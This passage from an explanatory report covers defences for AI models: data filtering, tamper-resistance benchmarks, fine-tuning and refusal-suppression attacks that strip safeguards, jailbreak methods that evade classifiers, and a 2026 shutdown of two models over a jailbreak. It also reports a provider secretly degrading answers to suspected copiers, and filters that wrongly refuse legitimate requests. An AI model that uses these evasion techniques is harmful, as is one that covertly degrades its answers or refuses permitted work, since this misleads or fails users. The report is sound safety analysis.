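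OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss-120b. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model's biology ability did not differ substantially from that of o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had trained on the full biology datasets. But halving a dataset leaves many facts in the remaining half, so this was a much weaker intervention than removing nearly every relevant document.

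Most public experiments since then have used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, but they suggest that filtering suppresses more knowledge as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights without medical text. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical words and phrases instead, it did only as well as one trained on unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing words and phrases also preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology, because the model could still learn from the rest of a document that contained a medical sentence.

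The gain against fine-tuning was smaller. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model trained with whole documents removed from its data needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one treated with Li and colleagues' unlearning method. Removing words and phrases instead raised the ratio to 13. Models filtered this way could also still learn to refuse medical questions, which matters if a developer wants refusals as a further layer of defence.

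Maiwald and colleagues tested the durability of data filtering on protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the trained models on viral proteins. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, recovering the lost performance cost less than $80. The computation needed grew at least 30-fold between models of 150 million and 3 billion weights, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. But most viral protein sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of data that *Deep Ignorance* relies on.

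Several large developers now filter their pretraining data but disclose little about it. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. When the study appeared, no leading developer had published precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it measured the effect. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro is an improvement, but it doesn't show how the model performs after someone fine-tunes it on hacking material.

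## Independent tests of tamper resistance, and the dispute over open release

The TAR and *Deep Ignorance* papers each used their own attacks and scoring, so it is hard to tell from them which method works better. In February 2026, researchers from the University of Waterloo, the research organisation FAR.AI and several other institutions published TamperBench, which puts many models through the same attacks and scores them the same way. The researchers got every model they tested to help with harmful requests while it kept most of its general ability. A developer that can't rely on its safeguards has to consider what the model could do without them and whether to publish it at all.

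### How TamperBench works

For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against tampering, including TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights those researchers had released, so a faulty reconstruction of a defence can't explain a poor result.

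The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two imitate accidents, in which someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Six fine-tune it on harmful material in different ways. The ninth disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, a program searched through 40 combinations of training settings, much as a real attacker could adjust settings and try again. There were about 7,500 trials in all.

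The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a test in which an automated judge scores each of the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and more specific and convincing answers score higher. General ability is the model's accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test used for TAR.

For each pairing, the team reported the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search can favour models that comply with every request but are no longer much use. When the team maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

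### What the attacks achieved

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective method was usually a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak and averaged 0.84. But ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an attacker loses little by choosing the simpler method.

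Larger models were no safer in a few preliminary trials. Under the same attack, Llama 3 reached 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion.

The five added defences made little difference overall. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, to about 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Eight of those 27 lost points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because the 10% limit applies to the reduced accuracy, the attacker ends up with a compliant model that isn't very capable, but the owner's model wasn't very capable before the attack either.

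Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models, with similar results. Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither of the two defences the team tuned kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning. Such methods might therefore help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can restrict its customers' data and training time. They do much less for a published model, because whoever downloads it chooses the data and training time.

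### Knowledge that the model never had

TamperBench measures whether a model agrees to help and how convincing its answer is, but not whether the answer is correct. It also leaves out defences that work by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model trained on filtered data might lose its refusals as easily as any other and then give confident but useless advice about viruses. The results therefore don't count against filtering, though they suggest that developers shouldn't expect a filtered model's refusals to survive tampering.

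A smaller independent test, *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), does measure knowledge. It fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Each time, it multiplied the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model got wrong by the model's accuracy on general questions, then averaged the products over the attack. A model scores well only if it keeps answering the biosecurity questions badly and the general questions well.

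TAR came last. Over the attack, its model got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong but only 14% of the general ones right. Random guessing would get roughly 75% wrong and 25% right, so the model must often have failed to choose an answer. Two other defended versions of Llama scored 0.321 and 0.297, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama, but differences this small mean little with only 100 questions per test.

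Microsoft's Phi-3, which had no special defence, came first with 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its training on high-quality synthetic text may explain this, which would fit the findings of *Deep Ignorance*. But they didn't test that explanation, and none of their defended models used data filtering.

### Longer training

Two papers from May 2026 help explain why the defences fail. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences and found two broad strategies. "Anchoring" defences, such as TAR, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let the model learn it but try to make the model's general ability collapse in the process.

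Both strategies assume that the attack will be limited. A developer may, for instance, train the model to withstand small changes to its weights or a short simulated attack. Further fine-tuning changes the model in ways that this training didn't cover. The developer could simulate longer attacks, but has to stop before release, after which the attacker can continue fine-tuning for as long as they choose.

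To test this, the team built six of the defences into four models and fine-tuned each with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total. Every model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

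The results varied more than the count of 72 out of 72 suggests, since one model's score rose by only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept the Zephyr model's score below 0.07 throughout, but it had also lowered that model's general accuracy from 66% to 43% before the attack. In some other runs, harmfulness rose while ability fell, which is part of what a self-destruction defence is meant to achieve.

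In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. Many of the defences therefore seem to have delayed the attack only slightly, although the paper's title suggests that they hold for a while and then wear away. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once at each speed. They measured how harmful the models became, which doesn't directly confirm the explanation.

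### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tested two simpler methods on models defended against fine-tuning. One suppresses an internal signal that accompanies refusals, and the other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. Both work without teaching the model anything, because they give access to what it learned in pretraining. Most harmful fine-tuning also teaches nothing new and mainly removes the model's tendency to withhold that knowledge, so a defence that blocks new learning can leave the knowledge accessible.

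SEAM, a self-destruction defence, reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 answered harmful requests to 2%, but suppressing the refusal signal raised it to 73%. The same change raised the rate from 5% to 26% with TAR. The team counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the change produced a harmful reply, which overstates what a single version can do. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

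The proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning or ART, rehearses the suppression of the refusal signal during training, much as TAR rehearses fine-tuning. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1, the team compared the two kinds of attack:

| Defence | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | After suppressing the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
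| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

ART protects against the type of attack used in its training but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gives some protection against both, but even in the better of the two results, the attacker still gets answers to 43% of harmful requests. ART also increased a small model's refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%. TAR's figure of 83% here, against 26% in the first experiment, shows how much these results depend on how the researchers train the defence. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting safety will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

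### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can instead assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could alter the model heavily but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

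Refusals fell to almost zero without noticeable damage to the model's abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts. A developer that tested only the released model would have learned little about its abilities. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

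OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Training gpt-oss for hacking brought little improvement, and without hints it completed none of the simulated network attacks.

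The altered version of OpenAI's model was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those other models to be harmful, so it probably underestimated them and overstated the difference. It may also have underestimated its own model, because the training data was limited and the tools were basic. OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small and released the model. Its tests support that conclusion for the abilities it measured in mid-2025, but OpenAI also set the risk level and decided whether to release the model.

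Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release, though experts increasingly recommend them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment, but says researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

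The most detailed successor is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written in November 2026 by Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, with the social enterprise Concordia AI. It asks developers to judge a model by what a well-funded attacker could make it do, and to set stricter limits than for a closed model of the same ability. Models with broadly acceptable risk go straight to open release. Riskier ones go first to vetted users or are available only through an online service, and developers withhold any model that crosses a red line.

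Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages of this kind. Security partners tested it first, other users then got access online, and the company published the weights last. The framework's account of the release mentions safety evaluations, but not whether they included malicious fine-tuning. Staging lets a developer stop if the early tests go badly, but once the weights are published, they are as public as those of any other open model.

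### The case for and against open weights

The strongest reason for caution is that open release can't be undone, while a developer can still open a closed model later. According to the framework, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, including attackers who lack the skill to do it themselves. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

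Hardware costs limit this danger somewhat. The largest open models are expensive to run and fine-tune, so misuse of them would come mainly from well-resourced groups, according to the framework. Cost is less of a barrier for smaller models, and would become less of one for large models after a few years of falling prices.

Open weights also have large benefits for research, competition and independence from suppliers. TamperBench and the independent tests of TAR were possible only because developers had published weights, and open weights let smaller firms compete without training a leading model themselves. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models because they help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and because the government wants American models to become a global standard.

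*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open release misses the real problem, because fine-tuning also removes the safeguards of closed models. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its online service. Keeping the weights private was not enough to protect the safeguards, but it left OpenAI able to inspect its customers' data, close their accounts or stop offering the service.

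Much of the disagreement comes from treating all open models alike. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that even the ten most downloaded differ greatly in ability and risk, and calls for safety assurances only before powerful models are released. This would exempt most open models, but someone would still have to decide which ones count as powerful.

That decision is becoming harder to avoid for models that can hack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Tamper resistance hardly matters for such a model, because an attacker has no refusals to remove. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before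 users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders benefit from the same abilities, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in.

### How soon the question returns

The time it takes open models to catch up determines how long a restriction on closed ones can help. Estimates vary with the abilities tested:

| Source | Date | What it compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
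| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general-ability figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show that the gap did not narrow between October 2025 and May 2026, but it has shrunk over a longer period. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at nearly ten months in December 2024 and 3.4 months in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 was the best open model. The models that narrowed the gap came from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. An American limit on open release would therefore not stop the release of the most capable open models unless China adopted one too.

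The British institute AISI published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It warns that the new figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

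Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that such progress defeats attempts to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. AISI concludes from the same gap that defenders with access to the best closed models have a short time to prepare. Both can be right, because six months is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, so a temporary restriction can be worthwhile even if it is certain to fail later. Six months is much too short to prepare a country for a new pathogen, so the same delay helps far less in biology.

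If open models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, an ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will reach an open one between March and July 2027. Independent tests of safeguards take longer than that. Llama 3, the basis of all five defended models in TamperBench, was nearly two years old when the study came out.

If developers compare each new model only with existing ones, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single step looking serious, because every open release raises the baseline for the next comparison. Wallace and colleagues recognised this in 2025 and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well. They also thought that at the current pace even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level, and that continuing to release them safely would probably require new methods.

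## Safeguards on models served online, and the shutdown of two models in June 2026

The developer of a closed model can keep improving its safeguards after release, because every request goes through its servers. It can check what customers send, cut off an answer halfway, give some customers more access than others and fix a weakness within days. But this central control also allows a single order to cut off every user. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide after the US government restricted them over an alleged jailbreak.

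### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic calls its main filters constitutional classifiers. These are programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, and the "constitution" is a set of written rules describing both categories. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the model may explain household chemicals or school chemistry lessons, but it may not help anyone acquire, purify or mass-produce restricted substances.

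Turning the rules into a filter takes four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that fit each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase this text and disguise it with known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The developer adds a large stock of ordinary requests, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat every mention of chemistry as suspicious.
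4. The developer fine-tunes language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

Because a language model writes the examples, the developer doesn't have to wait for real attacks. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate more examples.

The 2025 system had two filters. The input classifier read the whole request before the model answered. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The service cut the answer off once the estimate passed a set threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier for this by having it predict the label of a finished answer from its opening words.

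They tested two versions in different ways. For the prototype, they offered people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. None of their 113 reports contained even half-detailed answers to all ten questions, and no participant got fully detailed answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it useless as a product.

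The second version was practical. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 refusals, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A program had assembled the attacks in advance, which made the test easier than one against people who adapt to each refusal. Anthropic also says that someone found a universal jailbreak during a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers.

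Universal jailbreaks matter more than other jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who, like their best participant, has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten answers. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same method works at every step. The calculation overstates the protection, since a real attacker can retry or find a missing answer elsewhere.

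### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes customers who scattered a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent to a filter that hadn't seen the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, so an attacker might get past the filter but receive incorrect chemistry. The gap between those two scores suggests attackers could find tricks that weaken the model less.

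The remedy was an "exchange" classifier that reads the request and the answer together. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, Anthropic put a cheap check in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations reach the expensive one. The cheapest check is a linear probe, which reuses the signals that the model produces anyway while writing. At each token it calculates

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

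where ψ is the list of the model's internal signals, w is a list of trained weights (one for each signal), b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens during training. A harmful conversation may also start innocently. To avoid penalising the probe for scoring such an opening as harmless, they give errors the most weight where its harm score is highest. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the service combines the two scores.

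The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
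| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The other gains are less certain. The company says the refusal rate fell by 87%, but that is relative to the 0.38% published in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

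The evidence on robustness is also thin, because the counts of serious weaknesses are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four. By chance alone, that count would be one or zero about 12% of the time. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

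### How small error rates add up

Suppose that Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, receives 10 million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of them would block 5,000 a day, or about 1.8 million a year. At 0.38%, it would block 38,000 a day.

If 100 of the day's requests are dangerous and the filter catches 95 of them, the company has 5,095 flagged requests, fewer than 2% of them dangerous. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would therefore mostly punish innocent people, so it has to look for patterns over time.

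Wrongful refusals also affect some users more than others. Someone who asks for recipes may never be refused. But if half of the 5,000 wrongful refusals went to chemists who together sent 20,000 requests, one in eight of the chemists' requests would be wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters made more mistakes on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it accepted that the model would wrongly refuse many more requests. It initially blocked nearly all biology questions because it could not yet reliably tell which ones were dangerous, and it set the hacking filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic said only that the safeguards intervened, on average, in less than 5% of sessions.

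Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that a filter blocks because they are close to dangerous ones. A customer who gets slightly past the filter reaches only these harmless requests. Reaching something dangerous takes a stronger jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak would open a whole class of harmful behaviour. A wider margin keeps more minor jailbreaks from reaching anything dangerous, but it also blocks more legitimate requests, whether or not anyone is attacking.

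### One model at two levels of access

Developers can reduce that drawback by loosening the filters for people they have checked. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme for security teams or another for life scientists.

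The safeguards seem to reduce Fable's performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For cybersecurity, the company gives only Mythos's results, including 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws, so the effect of Fable's filters there is unclear. For the June version, Anthropic reported that the filters stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the filters.

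Access can also vary by subject. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable without the biology filters but with the hacking filters still on. For everyone else, blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer whose request was wrongly blocked got a worse answer instead of none. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its models with hacking abilities only to vetted researchers, companies and government partners.

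Attackers still have reason to steal approved accounts, so the accounts need monitoring, which requires records of their use. Anthropic keeps all Mythos traffic for 30 days by default to find attacks that span many requests. Retention can be a problem for a bank or a ministry that wants to check confidential code. Anthropic is developing monitoring that would run on data in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some verified security teams can opt out of retention.

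### Defences against distillation

Customers can also use an online model to build a rival through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of requests and training their own model on the answers. Their model may have much of the original's ability without its filters, even though they never obtain the weights. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to train competing models this way in authoritarian countries.

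A single request from someone trying to copy a model can look like anyone else's, so the developer has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Fable 5 had a classifier for this purpose. It sent suspected copying requests to Opus 4.8, so that the copier could learn only from the weaker model.

Anthropic also secretly limited Fable 5's answers to users suspected of trying to replicate the model. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the company apologised on 11 June after this came out.

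Secretly giving poor answers to suspected copiers helps protect a model, because they may train their own models on those answers. If they saw a notice, they could reword the request until it disappeared. But customers wrongly suspected of copying get the same poor answers and have no reason to distrust them. A hospital can work around a refusal, but it may act on a bad answer. Ferren warns that allies won't adopt a model if its developer can quietly weaken it. Anthropic's launch announcement promises a notice whenever a request goes to Opus 4.8, which is the better rule for anyone who depends on the model.

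### Two models go offline

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. The government did not officially publish the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents.

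Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the rule took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The letter itself did not require a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed online.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is unclear whether these rules apply here. A foreign customer who queries a model on an American server receives an answer, but the software never leaves the country, according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

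Researchers at Amazon identified the alleged weakness. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic understood the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

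Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new in these cases. It might still have helped an attacker with harder targets, which this comparison doesn't cover.

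Most of this is the account of Anthropic, which had a lot at stake. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had recently filed for a stock market listing and that a funding round had valued it at $965 billion. The government has given no comparable technical account, and Rasser could not establish whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims. Still, Anthropic named the models it tested, so Amazon could easily have exposed a false result.

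There may have been other motives for the order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others, in Kahn's article, suggested that the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Ferren cites reports that the White House was also reacting to news that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. The public evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most.

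### How the shutdown ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the company admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment of the old safeguards makes the original order harder to justify.

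Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for official tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". It is not publicly known whether the new filter or these promises did more to end the dispute.

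Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such checks would let an American hospital keep its service during another order like this one. They would also make such an order easier to issue, because the government could cut off foreigners without angering American customers.

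### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an order that set out a voluntary approach to the same models. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A separate presidential memorandum on AI and national security followed the order on 5 June.

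Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government would help select those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

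This arrangement would not have resolved the June dispute even if it had been ready. The tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether a filter can be bypassed, which was the subject of Amazon's report. The order also sets no minimum period of access, and its benchmarks leave out biology. The government had no finished process to use when it heard about the jailbreak, because the 60 days ran until 1 August.

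The White House met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner. The White House has a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on which models the framework covers and what happens to a company that declines to take part.

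Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could weaken safeguards by preventing tests like the one Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Fable 5 before its launch. In a brief initial testing window, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which none of the other outside testers had reported. The framework is also secret, so the public has to take it on faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith alone.

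After June, a company may also doubt that early access is really optional, because it has seen the government restrict a model within days of release, under a different law and without a published standard. This partly supports Conner's description of the framework as licensing in practice.

### Weak filters and hindered defenders

The government had good reason to worry about Fable's filters in general. Axios reports that the underlying model needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. A developer that releases such a model to hundreds of millions of people is relying on noticing a successful attack before the attacker does much damage.

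Amazon's finding was weak evidence that the bet had failed. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release one, because every filter in the industry has such gaps. Tests of Anthropic's classifiers support this, since even the strongest design let one serious attack through.

The order is even harder to explain for Mythos 5. Its users were trusted partners for whom Anthropic had removed the hacking filters, so a way round Fable's filters gave them nothing they didn't already have. Reports of unauthorised access would be a better reason to restrict Mythos, but the remedy is to check accounts, and nationality is a poor guide to which ones are compromised.

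Defenders lost time during the eighteen-day shutdown. Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to eight months, and wants American companies to use that lead to repair as much software as possible. Eighteen days is 7% to 20% of that lead, though defenders could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. The new classifier may hinder them more in the long run. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence, and in July closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse a break-in.

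Allies had the most reason to object, because the order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence service. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. The American organisations that regained access to Mythos on 26 June did so before the foreign partners, although attackers exploit the same software flaws everywhere.

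Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed a way to grade jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure, though probably high on ease of use. The first measure has the same flaw as comparing each open-weight model with earlier ones. As existing tools improve, a jailbreak that would have looked alarming in June may look minor a year later.

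A grading scheme also doesn't determine who should act on the grade. Rasser proposes a review agency with its own legal powers, including emergency remedies short of a full shutdown, and a way for allied countries to recognise one another's reviews. The agency could, for example, order a repair by a fixed date. The repair for Amazon's technique took less than three weeks. Critics expect industry or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that this danger already exists when one company can trigger a worldwide shutdown of another's product with claims that no independent body has checked.

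## Hidden backdoors and hostile attack: the TrojAI and AI Forge research programmes

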